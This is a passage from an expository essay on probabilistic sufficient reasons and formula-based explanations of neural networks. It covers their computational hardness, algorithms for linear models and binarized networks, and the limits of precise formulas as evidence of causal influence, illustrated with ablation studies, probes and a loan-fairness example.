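McMillan's greedy search often finds short formulas, but it can't show that no shorter formula is precise enough. Researchers have mostly studied this problem for formulas that fix some input features at their actual values, such as "pixel 3 is white and pixel 90 is black", and leave the others free.

Let f be the classifier, x the input we want to explain and S a set of input features. S is a δ-sufficient reason for the prediction if

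P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

where z is a random input. The general name is probabilistic sufficient reason, though some papers call S a δ-relevant set or a probabilistic abductive explanation. The probability on the left is the formula's precision, so δ does the same job as McMillan's α. Most of the theory assumes binary features and decides each free feature by a fair coin. With δ = 1, every input that agrees with x on S must then get the same prediction, which is the strict logical definition.

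An explanation can be much shorter if it allows a few exceptions. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with 1,000 binary features, all equal to 1 in the input. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the classifier outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. A strict explanation, which allows no exceptions, must fix the first feature and 250 others. If we fix only the first and set each of the other 999 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prediction changes only when fewer than 250 of them are 1, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰.

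### Adding a condition can lower precision

Adding a condition to a formula that has no exceptions can't create any, so the strict version is easy to shorten. We start with all the features, delete one whenever the rest are still sufficient, and stop when no single deletion works. At that point, deleting several at once can't work either.

This reasoning fails when δ is below 1. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues give an example with three binary features. The classifier outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. We want to explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1, 1).

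| Features fixed at 1 | Possible inputs | Inputs with output 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Any one | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Any two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With δ = 0.6, the empty set is precise enough, but the deletion method never finds it, because it starts with all three features and stops when no pair is precise enough. Adding conditions one at a time can also fail. With δ = 0.7, the only solution is to fix all three features, but the first condition lowers the precision and the second doesn't raise it, so there is no sign that a third will help.

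"As short as possible" can therefore mean three different things:

- A locally minimal set stops qualifying if we remove any one feature.
- A subset-minimal set contains no smaller set that qualifies.
- A minimum-size set has the fewest features of all the sets that qualify.

In the example, the full set is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the empty set is also precise enough. A subset-minimal set can also be larger than necessary. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a decision tree with three features and a threshold of 0.7. Features 1 and 2 together have a precision of 0.75, and neither is enough alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. But feature 3 alone has a precision of 0.7, which is just enough. The deletion method returns the pair if it removes feature 3 first, and feature 3 alone if it removes feature 1 first.

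Examples like the first one seem rare in practice. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal.

### Searching and counting

Finding a minimum-size set by brute force means searching through many candidate sets and measuring the precision of each. An image with 784 black-or-white pixels has about 2 × 10²² sets of ten pixels. Each set leaves 774 pixels free, so measuring its precision exactly could require checking about 10²³³ images.

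The complexity class NP contains problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. PP contains majority questions, which ask whether more than half of a huge number of cases meet some condition. In NP^PP, checking a proposed solution can involve answering majority questions. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe its standard example, which is setting some variables of a logical formula so that most settings of the other variables make it true. Choosing which features to fix is like setting the first variables, and the free features are like the other variables.

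Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a minimum-size δ-sufficient reason for a logical circuit is NP^PP-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class NP^PP. The result therefore also holds for neural networks that can simulate such circuits. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends it to networks with continuous inputs.

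*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the strict version is also hard for networks. That version belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class contained in NP^PP. Checking a strict explanation requires looking for only one exception, while a probabilistic explanation requires counting them. Allowing exceptions therefore makes explanations shorter but harder to find in the worst case.

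Finding a set that is only approximately the smallest is also hard. With n features, listing all of them gives an explanation at most n times as long as the shortest non-empty one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* shows that guaranteeing even a factor of n^0.99 is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee a result much better than listing every feature, unless P = NP (which would make every problem in NP quick to solve).

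### Decision trees are hard too

For a decision tree, precision is easy to compute by adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead to the prediction. A path that tests three free binary features, for example, has a probability of 1/8. The search is still hard, however. Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for every fixed δ, no efficient algorithm can always find a minimum-size set unless P = NP.

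They also proved that finding a subset-minimal set is hard if δ can vary from problem to problem. This is more surprising, because the deletion method quickly finds a subset-minimal set when δ is 1. They left open whether the problem is hard for a single fixed δ, such as 0.95.

The problem is easier for some trees. If changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a yes into a no, the deletion method finds a subset-minimal set for any δ. Both subset-minimal and minimum-size sets are also quick to find if each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree.

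These results concern the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects to treating such problems as unsolvable in practice. Programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables, even though their task is NP-complete. Arenas and colleagues used such a program to find explanations for decision trees, including trees trained on MNIST. The objection is weaker for networks, because measuring precision there requires counting inputs, and these programs are designed to search for a solution rather than count them. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) expected that NP^PP-hard problems would almost certainly be beyond the reach of current automated reasoners.

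### A small tolerance in the threshold

Linear models are the main exception. A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and predicts 1 if the total reaches a cut-off. In an example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the cut-off is 5, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the model predicts 1.

They give each feature a score, which here is the amount by which the total would fall if the feature changed. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing features in order of their scores gives:

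| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.875 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |

Adding a condition can still lower precision in a linear model. For instance, fixing features 1 and 5 gives a precision of 0.375, which is lower than fixing feature 1 alone. But precision never falls if we add features in order of their scores, and no other set of the same size has higher precision. We therefore don't need to search through sets of features. With δ = 0.8, for example, the answer must be features 1 and 3.

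The counting needed to compute the exact precision is still infeasible, even for a linear model with many features. We can estimate the precision from random samples, but we can't tell whether it is above or below δ if the two are extremely close. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore allow a small error ε. They pick a new threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to be very close to any of the precisions that matter. Their algorithm then finds a minimum-size set for the new threshold, with a small chance of failure.

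Someone who must guarantee a precision of at least 0.95 can instead pick a threshold δ between 0.95 and 0.96. This might make the explanation much longer, because raising δ slightly can multiply the minimum size by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but it is very sensitive to the tolerance and the chance of failure. Subercaseaux and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation for 500 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. By their formula, these settings require billions of samples at each step. The proof assumes that features are binary and set by fair coin flips. Allowing the same tolerance doesn't make the problem easy for decision trees or neural networks.

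### Shorter explanations for binarized networks

Izza and colleagues accept local minimality and use the deletion method. They start from a strict explanation and delete features as long as the estimated precision stays above the threshold. They tested this with a threshold of 0.99 on binarized neural networks, whose hidden units output only 1 or −1. Each network distinguished two digits in black-and-white versions of MNIST images.

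| Digits | Pixels in strict explanation | Pixels with δ = 0.99 | Average time for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 seconds |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 seconds |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 seconds |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 seconds |

Explanations became between one third and two thirds shorter across all seven digit pairs. The strict explanations took only about half a second each to compute. Most of the extra time for the shorter ones was spent estimating how many of the possible images get the same prediction. For zeros and eights, 11 of 100 attempts ran out of time.

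The precision of 0.99 applies to images whose free pixels are random, so it may be different on real handwriting.

For random forests, which are less demanding, Izza and colleagues estimated precision by sampling and set the threshold at 0.95. On a dataset of radar signals, explanations shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9. On a task that depends on whether a count is odd or even, they shrank only from 6.8 to 6.4, because leaving even one relevant feature free makes both answers equally likely.

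### One prediction or all of them?

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) found that the problem becomes much easier for the classifier as a whole. A global δ-sufficient reason is a set of features whose precision, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ when the features are fixed at each input's own values.

The three-feature classifier shows the difference:

| Features fixed | Precision for (1, 1, 1) | Average over all eight inputs |
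|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| Any one | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Any two | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The average precision never falls as we fix more features. Fixing a set of features sorts the inputs into groups that share the same values for those features, and the average precision is the chance that two random inputs from the same group get the same prediction. Splitting a group in two may make the predictions in one half more mixed, but it can't lower this chance overall.

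The deletion method therefore always finds a subset-minimal global set. Bassan and colleagues prove that the method is efficient for any model that makes predictions quickly, including a neural network, if the distribution comes from a dataset. Even with such a distribution, finding a subset-minimal set for a single prediction is still hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

However, a global set doesn't explain any particular prediction, because it lists features without the values that a formula would give them. It can also be less precise for a particular input than it is on average. Any two features in the example have an average precision of 0.625, but a precision of only 0.5 for the input (1, 1, 1).

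### Weighted sums as explanations

Koriche and colleagues extended the theory in September 2026 to explanations that give each feature a weight. In their example, a model predicts an 8% interest rate for a loan applicant. The explanation gives the applicant's low debt ratio a weight of -3 percentage points and their short credit history a weight of +11. The weights must add up to the model's prediction, and at most k of them can be non-zero.

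Such an explanation applies to every input with the same weighted sum, which can include inputs that differ from the original on the weighted features. Suppose features take the values 1 and −1, and the explanation gives equal weight to the first two features and none to the third. The explanation for (1, −1, 1) then also covers (−1, 1, 1), because both sums are zero. Results about fixed features therefore don't automatically apply, so Koriche and colleagues needed a new proof that finding the best such explanation is NP^PP-hard for neural networks.

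They avoid the counting problem by minimising a different error, which is how far the weighted sum is from the model's output across all sampled inputs, including those the explanation doesn't cover. The explanation covers at least a known share of the sample, so the error on the covered inputs can't exceed the error on the whole sample divided by that share. For a classifier, the error on the covered inputs is 1 minus the precision.

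This works best when the samples stay close to the original input. With five weighted features, the guarantee is:

| Chance that each feature changes | Error among covered inputs is at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32 times the total error |
| 27% | 4.8 times |
| 12% | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times |

A total error of 0.02 guarantees a precision of about 0.96 when each feature has a 12% chance of changing, but guarantees very little when the chance is 50%. The method can also miss good explanations, because a weighted sum may be reliable on the inputs it covers but match the model poorly on others.

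Koriche and colleagues offer an exact algorithm and a faster approximate one. The exact algorithm finds the best weights for the sampled data and proves them optimal within seconds on small and medium problems, but not on the largest. The two algorithms' errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths.

### What carries over to hidden units?

Adding a condition can lower a formula's precision, whatever its features are. The three kinds of minimality are therefore distinct for formulas about hidden units too, and deleting one bound at a time can't prove that a formula is as short as possible.

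The worst-case hardness also carries over to formulas over hidden layers. Any network with binary inputs can be given a new first hidden layer whose units copy those inputs. A bound such as "unit 42 is at least 0.5" then fixes an input feature, and any other bound that is true of the input either does the same or has no effect. A method that always found the shortest formula over this layer that is precise enough would therefore also find a minimum-size δ-sufficient reason, and finding one is NP^PP-hard. This doesn't show that the hidden layers of ordinary trained networks are hard cases.

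The efficient algorithm for linear models doesn't apply to the last hidden layer of a two-class network, even though the network is usually a linear model of that layer. The activations there are neither binary nor independent. No one has shown that locally minimal formulas over hidden units are usually subset-minimal, as they are for decision trees.

The result about global sets should apply to hidden units, because its proof only requires that the features sort inputs into groups. The on/off states of units do this well, but exact activations don't, because a single unit's value may be enough to identify the image.

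Researchers have already applied the strict definition, which allows no exceptions, to hidden layers. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) study networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. In their example, a network calls a bird a royal penguin, and the usual explanation is that it has a royal penguin's beak. The beak doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the network calls another image with an equally strong beak match an emperor penguin when it also strongly matches two emperor penguin features. Soria and colleagues look for enough similarity scores to guarantee the prediction, and they do this without a solver. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines similar explanations using human-named concepts in a hidden layer. It requires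 the prediction to hold for every combination of the remaining concepts, which may include combinations that no real image produces.

McMillan's version of the problem is easier in one respect, because he measures precision on a dataset. Counting a formula's exceptions among 20,000 images is easy, so the only difficulty left is finding the shortest formula. If we allow no exceptions, this is the set cover problem. Each bound excludes some of the roughly 18,000 images that aren't sevens, and we want the fewest bounds that together exclude them all. Set cover is NP-hard, but with this many images, always choosing the bound that excludes the most remaining images gives a formula at most about ten times as long as the shortest.

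That guarantee is of little use when the formulas have only three bounds, but shorter formulas can then be checked directly. With one lower and one upper bound per unit, there are only about 45 million pairs of bounds, so a computer could test every pair to see whether any of them makes a formula that is precise enough.

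## Does a precise formula show how the network reached its output?

McMillan concedes that an interpolant is a statistical explanation, not a causal one. The units in a formula may have no connection to the output and may only vary along with the units that do. This is possible even if the formula has high precision or has been proved to have no exceptions.

### A perfect predictor with no influence

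Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, x − 3)
- h₂ = max(0, 2x − 6)

The output score is 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂, and the network predicts "yes" when the score is at least 1. Since h₂ is always twice h₁, the formula "h₂ ≥ 2" is true exactly when the network predicts "yes". The formula has one atomic predicate and perfect precision and recall, and a solver could prove that it matches the prediction for every x. But the weight on h₂ is zero, so deleting h₂ would leave every prediction unchanged.

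The formula "h₁ ≥ 1" is just as short and precise, and it names the unit that the network uses. No dataset can distinguish the two formulas, because they are true of the same inputs. To tell them apart, we have to change the activations ourselves. For x = 5:

| Change | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | No |

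In an intervention, we change the activations that the formula names, keep the rest of the layer at its actual values, and let the network compute the later layers. If the named units produce the prediction, making the formula false should often change the output, and making it true on an input with a different prediction should often produce the output we are explaining.

No value of x gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the intervention can reveal something that counting can't. This is also a weakness of the method, because an unnatural combination of activations might make a large network behave in ways it never does on real inputs.

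Researchers usually set an activation to zero or to its average (ablation), or copy it from a run on another input (activation patching). A good test also includes a control. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one for a network that plays the board game Othello. If a unit responds when a move is legal along a certain diagonal, ablating the unit should make the network less likely to choose that move. The effect should be much smaller when a different line makes the same move legal.

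Setting a unit to zero may not change the prediction even when the unit contributes to it. Suppose we change the score in the small network to 0.5h₁ + 0.25h₂, which leaves all its predictions the same. For x = 5, each unit now contributes 1 to a score of 2. Setting either one to zero leaves a score of 1, so the prediction is still "yes" and neither unit seems to matter. But setting both to zero changes the prediction.

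*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this problem in a language model. Ablating one unit barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the feature over many units. The paper recommends removing the feature from all of them at once. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that even a successful ablation tests only whether a network uses a concept, not how.

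### Do predictive features influence the output?

Early experiments measured a unit's class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to others. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes work by Morcos and colleagues, who ablated units in image classifiers and found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and how much accuracy fell when it was ablated.

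But overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), ablating one unit reduced overall accuracy on 365 types of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. Selectivity did weakly predict the damage to the worst-affected class. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

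More recent experiments use probes, simple models trained to read information from hidden activations. Gopinath and colleagues describe Prophecy's rules as close to probing, and note that probing needs a separate step, such as an intervention, to establish a causal link with the output. Prophecy's three commands learn and test rules, prove them, and apply them to new inputs, but none intervenes on the activations.

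Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions in a network that counts the objects in simple images. The network divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from these patches, yet replacing the activations could change the answer from one to two. A search for precise formulas could therefore select units that no longer affect the answer and miss units that do.

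Choosing the most accurate predictor can even make the problem worse. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) searched the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B for a direction (a weighted combination of units) that represents a person's year of birth. To test each direction, they copied its value from a prompt about one person into a prompt about another and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the first person's birth decade.

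| How they chose the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the data | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Good fit, with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained directly on the intervention | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In the middle column, always guessing the average year would give an error of 1. In the last column, doing nothing would give 13.7, so the direction that best predicts the birth year has no useful effect on the answer.

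This happens because the best-fitting probe weights each independent direction by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny correlation. Part of the problem is overfitting, since the researchers trained the probe and measured its fit on the same 8,000 prompts. But the problem also appeared in a small network for which they had listed every possible input sequence up to a certain length, so there was no sampling noise. Testing on new data may therefore not reveal the problem.

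McMillan's formulas put bounds on single units, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But his search also doesn't account for how much a unit varies. A unit that ranges from 0.001 to 0.002 can provide as precise a bound as one that ranges from 1 to 2, even if it has far less effect on the next layer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma 2, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give about two. They then ablated equal numbers of features of each kind and counted how often the answer changed:

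| Features ablated | Average of five runs | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With a larger set of features from both rankings, the answer changed for up to 27% of statements. The features in the first row have an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the answer. The second row is more relevant to formulas. Features that predict well had several times the influence of random ones, so precision is some, but fairly weak, evidence of influence.

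Some rule-like units pass a strict ablation test. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) identifies units in a puzzle-solving network that respond when only one digit can go in a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, ablating the units for one cell lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell.

### Scoring sufficiency and necessity

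In September 2026, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, proposed a score for whether being in a region of input space is both enough for an output and required for it. The basic version multiplies two shares:

score = share of inputs inside the region that get the output × share of inputs outside it that don't

The first share is precision, which is 0.984 for the earlier invented formula for sevens. The second share is 0.911, because 8,998 of the 9,875 images that don't satisfy the formula get another prediction. The score is therefore 0.984 × 0.911, or about 0.897, which seems high for a formula that is false for 877 of the 1,000 sevens. A formula true of a single seven and no other image scores slightly higher, with 1 × 9,000/9,999, or about 0.900. When an output is rare, most inputs outside any region lack it, so the second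 share is high whether or not the region is necessary for the output.

The basic version also can't detect a unit with no influence. On the small network, it gives "h₂ ≥ 2" a perfect score, just like "h₁ ≥ 1".

The version that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments does intervene on selected features. They take the selected features from one input and the rest from another, then run the model on the mixture. Sufficiency is the share of mixtures for which the model gives the output when the selected features come from inside the region, and necessity is the share for which it doesn't when those features come from outside.

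The same swap would work on hidden units. Suppose half of all inputs to the small network get "yes". If we take h₂ from an input that satisfies its formula and h₁ from a random input, the prediction is "yes" half the time, so sufficiency and necessity are both 0.5. For h₁, both are 1. If the selected features have no influence, the two scores always add up to 1. Their sum minus 1 is the average effect, which is how much more often the output occurs when the selected features come from inside the region than from outside.

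Chen and colleagues tested 18 methods on neural networks trained on four tables of data. These are some of the results for a network that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with the average effect added:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Rule-based representation learner | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.97 |
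| Decision tree | 0.490 | 0.597 | 0.09 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 0.483 | 0.527 | 0.01 |

The last three methods learned rules that predict the network's output, but the features in the decision-set rules had almost no effect on it. One possible reason is that several attributes of a mushroom carry the same information, so changing one of them may not be enough to change the prediction.

Chen and colleagues' method had the highest combined score on all four tables, from 0.750 to 0.988. It trains on this score, which gives it an advantage over most of the other methods. Its regions have curved boundaries that can depend on products of features, so they are harder to read than a short conjunction.

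### Is a reliable prediction enough?

McMillan argues that the lack of a causal link isn't a problem if we want confidence in a prediction and don't need to know how the network arrived at it. This is reasonable for some purposes. For example, Gopinath and colleagues used precise rules to skip a network's later layers, which works whether or not the units in the rule influence the output.

It is less clear how a formula gives us confidence in a prediction we have already seen, because its precision doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. The formula can increase our confidence only if we also think its conditions are good reasons for the conclusion. A sharp corner at the upper right is a good reason to call a digit a seven, but we can't tell whether "unit 76 is at least 3.5" is a good reason for anything until we find out what the unit responds to.

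McMillan also argues that short, precise formulas show that the network's representation is highly redundant. If three of 4,732 units are enough to predict the output with a precision of 98%, the other 4,729 rarely lead the network to a different output. This may be because the other units carry much the same information, as h₁ and h₂ do, or because the network depends mainly on those three. Ablating the three units would help to distinguish these cases.

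Any redundancy in the information may come from the images. McMillan's pixel formulas predicted the output with a precision of 0.996 from about 12 of 784 pixels, which no network had processed. Handwritten digits are so regular that a few measurements of almost any kind might identify them. Short formulas could still help compress a network, as McMillan suggests, because redundant units may be removable whatever the source of the redundancy.

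### When an acceptable variable stands in for a forbidden one

McMillan suggests using interpolants to judge whether a decision is fair. We may accept a decision if a formula predicts it well and mentions only variables we consider a rational basis for it, and we may reject it if the formula depends on irrelevant or irrational variables.

Suppose a network decides on loans for 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. It is acceptable for the decisions to depend on credit history but not on ethnicity.

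| | Short credit history | Long credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 190 | 10 |
| Others | 10 | 790 |

The network ignores credit history and refuses every minority applicant. The formula "the applicant has a short credit history" predicts refusals with a precision of 190/200, or 0.95. Its recall is also 0.95, and its lift is 4.75. By McMillan's test, we would accept the 190 refusals the formula explains, even though the network discriminates in every one.

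An intervention would expose the problem, because changing an applicant's ethnicity would change the decision, but changing their credit history wouldn't. The exceptions to the formula also point to ethnicity, since the ten applicants with short histories who got loans were all outside the minority, and the ten with long histories who were refused were all in it. If credit history and ethnicity matched perfectly, though, there would be no exceptions.

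The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a second network never receives the applicants' ethnicity and refuses everyone with a short credit history. "The applicant belongs to the minority" now has a precision of 0.95, so someone who found this formula first would conclude that the network had used ethnicity. An intervention would show that it used credit history. But the network still refuses 95% of the minority and about 1% of everyone else. Whether that is fair depends on whether a short credit history is a good enough reason to refuse a loan, and neither precision nor an intervention measures that.

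A more cautious version of McMillan's test would run the search twice, with and without the forbidden variables. For the first network, the search that includes ethnicity would find a formula with a precision of 1, which should make us suspicious of the formula with a precision of 0.95.

### What can a user conclude from a rule?

Someone who is refused a loan may want to know what the model would do with a slightly different application. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, ask whether an explanation can support any such conclusion. They describe what the user knows in three steps:

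1. The user starts with a class of models that the real one might belong to, such as all decision trees with at most ten levels.
2. The prediction for one input rules out every model that would have made a different prediction for it.
3. The explanation rules out every remaining model for which it would be false.

We then draw a random sample of other inputs and list every combination of predictions the remaining models could make on it. The explanation is informative if step 3 has some chance of making this list shorter than it was after step 2. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is uninformative because it rules out nothing new.

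Günther and colleagues apply this definition to several kinds of explanation, including anchors, the rules about input features that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. For decision trees, the result depends on the rule's precision and on what the user knows about the tree:

| Depth of the tree | Precision of the rule | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| No known limit | Between 0 and 1 | No |
| No known limit | Exactly 1 | Yes |
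| Known maximum | Any | Yes |

The first row is surprising, because a rule with a precision of 0.98 seems to say a lot about the inputs that satisfy it. To see why it holds, suppose the user asks about 1,000 such inputs. Choose any combination of predictions for them, even one where all 1,000 are exceptions to the rule. We can build a tree that makes exactly those predictions and still gives the rule a precision of 0.98:

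1. Draw a box around each exception, small enough that all the boxes together contain at most 2% of the probability inside the rule's region.
2. Give the inputs in these boxes the other prediction.
3. If the boxes contain less than 2%, add exceptions elsewhere in the region to make up the difference.
4. Give everything else in the region the prediction that the rule is meant to explain.

The tree may need to be extremely deep, but a user who knows of no limit on its depth can't rule it out. Every combination of predictions is therefore still possible after the user sees the rule.

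A maximum depth blocks this construction. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ end points, so it can isolate only a limited number of boxes. Some samples use up all the end points, which fixes the tree's predictions almost everywhere else and can make the stated precision impossible. A precision of 1 also blocks the construction, because it leaves no probability for exceptions. This must be the true precision, as with a rule that a solver has proved for all inputs, and finding no exceptions in a dataset isn't enough to establish it.

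The theorem concerns only what the user can rule out with certainty, so it does less damage to high precision than it might seem to. We built the tree after choosing the 1,000 inputs. If we instead fix the tree first and then draw 1,000 inputs at random from those that satisfy the rule, we should expect about 20 exceptions, and the chance that all 1,000 are exceptions is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰. A precision of 0.98 is therefore very useful for predicting the output for a random input that satisfies the rule, but it gives an applicant no guarantee about the effect of one particular change to their application. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of their theory to future research.

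They also prove that any finite number of imperfect rules is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, as long as the rules don't overlap. Overlapping rules can reveal more. Suppose one rule covers 30% of inputs and a narrower rule inside it covers 20%, and each has exceptions on 1% of all inputs. All the exceptions to the broader rule must then lie inside the narrower one, so the 10% of inputs covered only by the broader rule contain no exceptions.

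The theorem covers rules about the inputs of decision trees on tabular data, so it doesn't directly apply to formulas over hidden units. A similar argument might work for a user who can see the activations of one layer but knows nothing about the layers after it. The formula then describes a box in the space of activations, and a sufficiently complicated function could place the exceptions anywhere in that box. But a network of known size, like a tree of known depth, can isolate only a limited number of exceptions. If the formula is about the last hidden layer, the output scores are usually just weighted sums of that layer's activations, so the formula may rule out a great deal.

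A user who has the whole network can run it on any input. By Günther and colleagues' definition, no formula could be informative for that user, because they already know the function exactly. They may still not know which hidden units the network relies on, and would have to intervene on the units to find out.
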